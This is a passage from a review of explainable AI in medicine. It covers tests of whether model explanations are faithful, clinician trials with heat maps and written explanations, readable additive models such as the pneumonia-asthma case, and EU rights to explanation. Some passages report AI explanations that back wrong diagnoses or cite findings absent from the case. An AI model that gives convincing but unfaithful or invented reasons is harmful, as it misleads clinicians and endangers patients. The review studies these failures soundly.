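| Nothing | Heart failure | Heart failure |
| Fluid in the lungs | Heart failure | Heart failure |
| Weakly pumping heart | Heart failure | Heart failure |
| Both findings | Answer changes | Heart failure |

Both models score 0 out of 2 when the findings are removed one at a time, although one explanation is faithful and the other is false. Removing both findings together reveals the difference. Easy cases often contain several findings that each point to the same diagnosis, which is another reason correct answers might get low scores.

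Testing every combination of five concepts would take 31 runs per question instead of five. For the newborn, the most useful test would be to remove the facial features and the mother's substance use together. If the answer changed, at least one of them had mattered. If it didn't, the model might have relied on the heart defect alone or on some detail it hadn't cited. Researchers could also record the probability of each answer, since removing a finding might lower the model's confidence from 95% to 60% without changing its answer.

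Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can distort their score, and leave removing several concepts at once to future work. Removing several concepts can leave too little information for any diagnosis, so a changed answer wouldn't always show that the model had used them as it described.

### Rubrics for clinical reasoning

Researchers more often grade a model's medical reasoning against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed these rubrics and found none that tests whether the stated reasons led to the answer. A rubric can't test this because it grades only the text.

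Jiang and colleagues found one clinical study that tested this, by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted the steps of a model's reasoning one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, and those improved it about as often as they made it worse. Like the test by Bolla and colleagues, this method can't distinguish a useless step from one that repeats information given elsewhere.

Rubrics are better at finding omissions. Ismail and colleagues wrote five difficult cases with 184 criteria, weighted by importance to patient safety. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones, such as sending a patient for emergency care. An explanation that omits the need for emergency care is dangerous even if every reason it gives is faithful. Five cases are too few to estimate reliably how often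 models make such omissions.

### Rare cases, correlated findings and new scanners

Some weaknesses of explanations matter more in medicine than elsewhere, because doctors most need help with unusual patients, and researchers have tested explanations least on these patients. Sadanandan and Behzadan's X-rays with detailed markings included eight with a collapsed lung and only one with a lung lesion. Exam questions also tend to describe typical cases, in which a shortcut and the correct reasoning lead to the same answer.

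Medical findings are also strongly correlated, because one disease usually causes several of them and doctors then add treatments to the record. A model can therefore easily use one finding and cite another in its explanation, as with the heart drug. The correlation also makes this mistake hard to detect by removing one finding at a time.

A model's behavior can also change when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when another hospital adopts the model. The convolutional network tested by Chapagai and colleagues detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH. At Stanford, with the same cut-off for a positive result, it detected only one of 121 cases. It still usually scored patients with edema higher than those without it, but almost none of the scores reached the cut-off. Software that shows a heat map only for positive findings would have shown nothing for the other 120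 cases. The hospital would have had to compare the model's outputs with its own patients' diagnoses to discover the problem.

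## How explanations affect clinicians' decisions

Doctors can misuse a model's advice by accepting it when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). A good explanation would reduce both errors. An explanation that only makes the advice more convincing will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance, but it may still raise average accuracy.

Suppose a model advises on 100 cases and is right in 80. Without an explanation, doctors accept 70% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. With one, they accept 90%, again whether it is right or wrong. Count a decision as correct if the doctor accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice:

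| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 62 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

This explanation would look like a success in a trial that reported only accuracy, although the doctors now catch 2 errors instead of 6. They are no better at telling right advice from wrong, and would make more correct decisions (80) if they accepted all the advice without reading it. The improvement depends entirely on the model being right more often than wrong. If the model were right in only 40 cases, the same explanation would lower the number of correct decisions from 46 to 42.

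Real cases are more complicated than this example, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. But the example shows that a trial needs some wrong advice and a comparison group that sees the advice without the explanation. Many trials lack one or the other. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether lung cancer patients would respond to treatment, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP scores. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but the effect of the scores can't be separated from the effect of the predictions.

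### Biased models and heat maps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

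The clinicians first assessed two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One version gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

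Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Even a 7.2-point benefit would leave about a third of the damage. The Hospitalist reports that the damage came mainly from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have.

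The researchers had expected the heat maps to reveal the biased models, because the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of maps that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. To recognize the bias, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, remember that bones thin with age, infer that the model is using age, and conclude that its pneumonia prediction is unreliable. Nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, so many of them had no reason to make these inferences. The researchers suggest that a description in words might work better.

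### Marks that a doctor can check

An explanation takes less effort for a doctor to use if it points to something visible in the patient. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested annotations on head CT scans with 50 radiologists and 75 novices (other doctors and medical trainees). Each participant looked for bleeding inside the skull on the same 50 scans in three separate sessions, one with no advice, one with a prediction, and one with a prediction and annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

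The annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as with no advice. This figure excludes cases with wrong advice and combines the effect of the annotations with the effect of the prediction.

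Gaube and colleagues conclude that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. This may be partly because the advice was right for 80% of the scans, which gave participants four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. A hospital with a less accurate model might find that overreliance does more harm.

It makes sense that annotations would help more than the heat maps in Jabbour's trial, because a radiologist can check the marked spot for blood without working out how the model reached its answer. This is harder when the model misses a bleed, since it leaves no mark to check.

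Ordinary heat maps seem to add little to a prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

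### More trust with little more accuracy

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tried to give doctors explanations in the terms they use themselves. They trained a model on 3,611 skin images in which dermatologists had marked the features they use for diagnosis. The model listed the features it detected, such as gray patterns, and outlined them on the image.

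The researchers asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
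| Agreement when the model was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the model by 17.52%. The 0.9-point gain in accuracy and the rise in agreement with wrong advice could easily be due to chance, but the small rise in overall agreement was statistically significant. The phases always came in the same order, so some of the extra confidence and trust may have come from practice.

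A 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant improvement. With explanations, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 2.8 percentage points higher than with a standard model. That gain is less than half of what the AI's diagnosis alone had added in the first study.

### When a language model writes the explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting the same advice from an AI model. In the study, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 images of moles and judged whether they were melanomas. The model was right about ten images and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by the vision-language model GPT-4V.

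| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Presentations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations had the highest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, but only because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, this advantage would disappear once accuracy fell below about 58%.

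GPT-4V generated its explanations after receiving the other model's prediction, so when the prediction was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong diagnosis. Its explanation for one harmless mole included the claim that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This doesn't show what the other model used to make its prediction. People followed the written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor.

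#### Primary care physicians

In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. The model's advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 points, and wrong advice hardly lowered it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist the model's errors.

That conclusion needs some caution because the physicians' first diagnosis, made without help, was right only 11.5% of the time. If a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis, they have been misled, but their accuracy doesn't change. A comparison with 320 medical students supports the conclusion better. On the same task, the students relied on the model more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

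Written explanations helped the physicians least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation. This is true of the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. With written explanations, however, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. These figures come from a preprint; according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

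#### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI advice. The other groups received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as step-by-step reasoning, or as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons.

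Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped them spot GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this:

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Agreement with right advice | Agreement with wrong advice |
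|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |
| Five diagnoses (first on the list) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong advice much more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw the plain diagnosis. They did better than the plain-diagnosis group, apparently because they accepted more correct advice and received more of it, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

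The researchers tried to separate these effects. The advantage of showing the reasoning remained after they adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. But it was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. The researchers note that this restriction also removes cases in which the format may have mattered most. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often would tend to raise their accuracy.

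#### Invented evidence

A wrong explanation can also cite evidence that doesn't exist. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the AI's suggestions for three of the six cases. One suggestion was a diagnosis of ALS (a fatal nerve disease) for a woman whose symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, which is treatable. It cited a muscle test result that was not in the case.

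Physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. No group received the same wrong diagnoses without the invented supporting evidence, so the trial doesn't show how much that evidence contributed to the lower score. Still, some training was not enough to protect doctors, even against a claim they could refute by checking the record.

### Telling doctors how sure the model is

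A model can also show its uncertainty instead of giving reasons. In the third phase of the first study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians saw whether the model was confident. Their trust was practically the same for confident predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96). Their confidence in their own diagnoses was only slightly higher when the model was confident (7.82 versus 7.69).

A hospital can use a model's uncertainty without asking doctors to interpret it. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) evaluated a strategy in which a model reads chest X-rays first and passes the uncertain ones to physicians. This strategy was more accurate than either the model or the physicians alone, because physicians tended to do better on the X-rays where the model was uncertain. Its weakness is that no physician reviews the mistakes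 the model makes with high confidence.

### What doctors and patients prefer

People's opinions of an explanation poorly predict how it affects their decisions. In Spitzer's study, radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points between formats. In the brain-scan trial, novices in particular found annotated advice more useful than plain advice, and in Xu's study, people with less training deferred most to the model.

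Preferences still matter, because doctors and patients want explanations for different purposes. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but patients were more satisfied with counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. One likely reason is that patients can sometimes act on a counterfactual, such as "your risk would be lower if you stopped smoking". But stopping smoking may affect the model's prediction differently from the patient's actual health, so a satisfying counterfactual can still be bad medical advice.

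Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on a model's output in their own work, while the experts emphasized technical details and performance figures. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that clinicians often aren't asking for a more complete account of a model's computation.

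### Expertise, timing and real hospitals

An explanation that helps an expert can mislead a beginner. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining skin lesions under magnification gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone and the largest drop when the researchers added explanations. An expert can check a claim such as "irregular border" against the many borders they have seen, but a beginner may rely on the explanation to decide what they are seeing.

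Xu and colleagues also found that people who deferred to the model had been less accurate without it. This result follows partly from their definition, which counted people as deferential if they misdiagnosed every image that the model misdiagnosed. A weak diagnostician could do that while ignoring the model.

Seeing the advice first also seems to increase its influence. When physicians saw the model's diagnosis and a written explanation before giving their own answer, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they answered first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones barely helped. Both results make sense if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they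 see the model's, which protects against its errors but may lead them to disregard some of its correct advice.

Checking an explanation takes time. In the brain-scan trial, correct annotated advice saved an average of 1.8 seconds per scan, a difference that was not statistically significant. The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer's study averaged 189 words, or about 45 seconds of reading at an ordinary pace, and the radiologists had no time limit. In a busy emergency department, a doctor might skip the explanation or take its presence as a sign that the advice is sound.

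The trials differ from practice in other ways too. Physicians in Xu's study diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, without examining the patient or asking about symptoms. Participants also received wrong advice often, in about one in five cases in several trials. A doctor who has seen a model be right a hundred times in a row may be less alert to its next error.

Radiologists who already use such software also have concerns that explanations don't address. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists*, studied radiologists in a US teleradiology network who use a tool that flags possible brain bleeds. The study suggests they might accept the tool more readily if it showed more accurately where a bleed was, but also if it raised fewer false alarms and delivered results sooner.

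## Readable models, clinical testing and legal duties to explain

A hospital that doubts post hoc explanations can use a model simple enough to read without a separate explanation, or it can test an opaque model thoroughly and rely on the test results. In either case, the law may still require someone to give reasons.

### Models that people can read

An additive model works out a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also allows contributions from some pairs of features:

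g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j, fⱼ is a curve that turns this value into a contribution, and fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of values. E[y] is the expected outcome, which is the probability p if the outcome is either death or survival. The function g turns p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is the baseline. The curves can take almost any shape, whereas a linear model allows only straight lines. Training first fits the single-feature curves, then searches for pairs that account for the remaining errors.

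If the baseline risk is 10%, the log odds are −2.20. In the pneumonia model built by Caruana and colleagues, an age of 86 adds about 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other contribution is zero, the total is at least −0.85, or a risk of about 30% or more. A doctor could check this by hand. These contributions are the model's actual terms, whereas LIME's coefficients only approximate a model. The earlier risk formula with findings *a* and *b* also has this form, and it would show the interaction that LIME hid as a separate term.

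A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides the output. MYCIN's developers wrote its rules by hand, but an algorithm can learn a short list from data. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

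A concept bottleneck model splits a neural network in two. The first part takes an image and predicts concepts that a doctor would recognize, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray. The second part uses only those concepts to predict the severity of the arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that concept and get a new severity prediction.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

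In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another system in the project learned readable rules. One rule rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same data.

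The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the networks without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment, and if a network had learned to rate them as low-risk, they would have been sent home. The project used logistic regression instead, in which anyone could find and change the weight for asthma.

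Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. The model had one term for each of 46 features and 10 terms for pairs of features, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. Its graph for asthma showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, so the model had learned the old pattern again. The researchers could correct this by deleting the term or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

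The other graphs revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier and more aggressive care too. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape, and the researchers discovered that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal rate as zero, and 91% of patients had that value.

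#### What the graphs couldn't settle

The asthma graph shows how asthma affects the model's prediction, but not why the pattern is in the data. That explanation came from people who knew how hospitals treated these patients. For chest pain, Caruana and colleagues only suspected an explanation, and they wanted further investigation before changing the model.

The graph for age is even less clear. Risk jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86, but the graph doesn't show why. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artifact of training, since the data become less reliable at that age.

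The model also doesn't show what the correct contribution for asthma would be. Deleting the term gives asthma patients the same score as otherwise similar patients without asthma, which still understates their risk if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. Redrawing the graph requires a number that can't be estimated from the data, because so few of these patients went without intensive care.

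Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the graphs for other features. If a developer removed asthma and retrained, some of its effect could reappear under a correlated feature such as chronic lung disease. Editing the finished model avoids this, but doesn't remove any part of the effect already captured by other terms.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

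In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice because it gives people a reason to keep using them. She disputes the usual excuse that readable models are less accurate. Many different models often fit the same limited data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a reason to expect a good readable model but doesn't prove that one exists, so someone has to look for it.

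*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) criticizes most people for never trying to build a readable model. It traces this to the field's origins in low-stakes tasks such as recognizing handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm. In high-stakes decisions, even one false alarm or missed case may be unacceptable.

Caruana and colleagues compared several kinds of model on the pneumonia data and on a larger dataset about patients who return to the hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC of each:

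| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the best or practically equal to the best on both tasks. These figures are over ten years old, but a newer comparison reached a similar conclusion. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model and seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

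#### Images and free text

These comparisons don't extend to scans or clinical notes. An additive model of an X-ray would have a graph for the brightness of each pixel, and no doctor could learn anything from those graphs. No one has written a rule list that can read a free-text case history and answer whatever a doctor asks about it.

Concept bottlenecks are a partial solution for images, but the part of the network that detects the concepts remains opaque. If such a model reports fluid around the lung and predicts heart failure, the doctor can follow the step from fluid to heart failure. But checking whether the model detected the fluid itself or a shortcut, such as a marker on the image, is as hard as in any other network. The concept scores can also carry extra information. If the first part of the network gives a bone spur 0.7 in one hospital's images and 0.8 in another's, the second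 part can use the difference to identify the hospital, while the doctor sees only that a bone spur is likely.

#### Four thousand terms

Even an additive model can have too many terms for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues trained one to predict hospital readmission that had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. They therefore showed, for each patient, only the six terms that raised the predicted risk the most.

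One patient had a predicted 93% probability of returning to hospital. The top six terms, which included 40 previous hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year, added 1.49 to the log odds. Going from the average patient's risk of 8.9% to 93% takes a rise of about 4.95, so these six terms account for less than a third of the difference, and the other terms together account for the rest. The listed contributions are accurate, which LIME can't guarantee, but a doctor who reads only the top six has a partial explanation of the prediction.

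#### Readable features with hidden causes

A second high-risk patient's top six terms were all drugs, including chemotherapy, steroids and a treatment for nausea. Caruana and colleagues infer that the patient's cancer was responding poorly to aggressive treatment, but the model does not contain this explanation. It adds 0.18 for the dose of the nausea drug, and a doctor has to work out that the drug is a sign of chemotherapy, which is a sign of the disease.

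Someone who took the graph as medical advice might conclude that withholding the nausea drug would help. Withholding it would lower the model's estimate without making the patient any less likely to return. Caruana and colleagues warn against this mistake and point out that readable models make it tempting.

Rudin's case is therefore strongest for data with a moderate number of meaningful features, where a readable model may be just as accurate as an opaque one and lets experts catch errors like the asthma pattern. For models that process scans or conversations, researchers can so far build the readable versions she calls for only in part.

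### Testing a model without explaining it

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly why it works. Theories about how the body works have often been incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing rationale can be worse than one with good trial results. London concludes that developers should show a model is accurate for a clearly defined task, and that regulators shouldn't give up accuracy to get an explanation.

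Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argue that a heat map leaves a doctor to guess what the model found in the highlighted area, and that people tend to guess something favorable. They consider thorough testing, including at hospitals that didn't supply the training data, a more direct way to establish that a model is safe. They still consider explanations useful when developers look for faults or audit a whole system. They object to offering explanations as reassurance about one patient, and later trials with clinicians mostly support this objection.

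#### Errors that a test can't reveal

In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana imagines a model trained on a million patients that scores an AUC of 0.95 on test data, and asks whether a hospital can safely use it. He answers no, because an expert must first be able to understand and edit the model. The pneumonia case shows why a high test score is not enough, since the asthma pattern improves the model's score on that data and correcting it could lower the score.

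London could answer that the hospital tested the wrong thing. The models predicted who would die under the usual care, whereas the hospital needed to know who would die if sent home. That is correct, but someone has to notice the difference, and here the researchers noticed it by reading a rule.

A trial in which the model's advice determined who was admitted would test the effects of following that advice, but it would reveal the error only by sending asthma patients home. Running the model alongside normal care without acting on its advice would be safer, but asthma patients would still go to intensive care, which would again hide their underlying risk.

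Trials can also miss harm to small groups. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 5,000 pneumonia patients, 1% of them pregnant, to care with or without a model. Each group would include about 25 pregnant women. If the model doubled their risk of death from 10% to 20%, an average of five would die in the group with the model and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

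Reading a model does not reveal all of its errors. The asthma pattern stood out because every doctor knew that asthma is dangerous. A wrong pattern that matched medical opinion would attract no attention, and only a test could reveal it.

#### Consent and the right to object

One objection to opaque models is that patients can't properly consent to treatment based on advice that nobody can explain. London's examples count against this, since patients consent to lithium even though doctors don't fully understand how it works. Patients need to know how likely a treatment is to help people like them and what the risks are, and a good trial can provide that information.

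However, a clinical trial won't reveal the values built into a model. If a model ranks cancer treatments by expected survival, a patient who would accept a shorter life with fewer side effects needs to know the basis for the ranking. One sentence about the model's purpose would be enough, without explaining how it computes the results.

Test results are least useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. A bank could prove that its model is right about 95% of applicants, but a refused applicant still wouldn't know whether the model had used the wrong income or someone else's debts. European law gives such people a right to more information than an accuracy figure.

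### A refused phone contract in Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy. CK asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

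The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

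Those two words in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The Austrian court that referred the dispute saw clear signs that the information CK received was false. The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed indicated very good credit, but the real assessment had treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month. An explanation of the disclosed score could have been clear and convincing without explaining the refusal. The CJEU held that if the Austrian court confirmed the discrepancy, the company had to explain it.

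The person must also be able to understand the explanation. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges linked these requirements to the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

#### Which explanations would satisfy the court?

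The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. A company can produce one by changing the data and rerunning its model, even if nobody can read the model. An additive model would make this easier, because the company could calculate the effect of each change from the model's graphs.

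SHAP scores are a poorer fit because they don't show a person what would have changed the decision, and they may assign importance to data the model didn't use for that person. A surrogate has to identify the data the original model used, and it may not do so even if the two models' outputs closely match. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would probably fail for the same reason as a list of every step. A language model's account of its own decision would need checking before anyone could say it described what was actually applied.

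Counterfactuals also have limits. CK might learn from one that a different address would have led to approval, but not whether using the address was justified. CK would still have to trust that the company ran the model honestly. To let CK verify the explanation, an expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula and a list of other scores calculated in the same way over a year.

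Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance, as Austrian law generally did. A regulator with access to the model could test the company's explanation in ways an applicant can't.

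The ruling applies less widely in medicine than in lending, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. But in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the CJEU had already treated a credit score as an automated decision where the company receiving it relied heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that let a risk score determine who got an appointment.

The GDPR may change. Proposed amendments were still being negotiated in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and Freshfields (2026) reported that agreement on the data rules was expected in the first half of 2027.

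### The EU AI Act and its postponed dates

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organization uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right covers decisions in which a human took part.

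Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used for credit scoring, health insurance pricing and the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so a patient couldn't use Article 86 to ask why a program had flagged their X-ray.

Article 13 requires developers of both kinds of high-risk system to make the system transparent enough for the organizations that use it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state its accuracy and known risks. Developers owe this duty to the hospital, and its patients can't invoke it.

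The European Union postponed much of this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on July 27, 2026. The main rules for Annex III systems now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for systems in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Systems on the market before the new start dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

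It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, while the postponement covers parts of Chapter III. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, everything not listed as an exception applies from August 2, 2026, which would include Article 86. But the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. A company could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027, because none will be classified as high-risk before then. The regulation doesn't address this argument.

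For medical devices, Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives August 2, 2028 as the compliance date for most products that contain AI, but that could change. In May 2026, legislators rejected a proposal to remove devices from the Act's direct requirements, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) expects the question to return when legislators revise the rules for devices.

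#### How little might be enough

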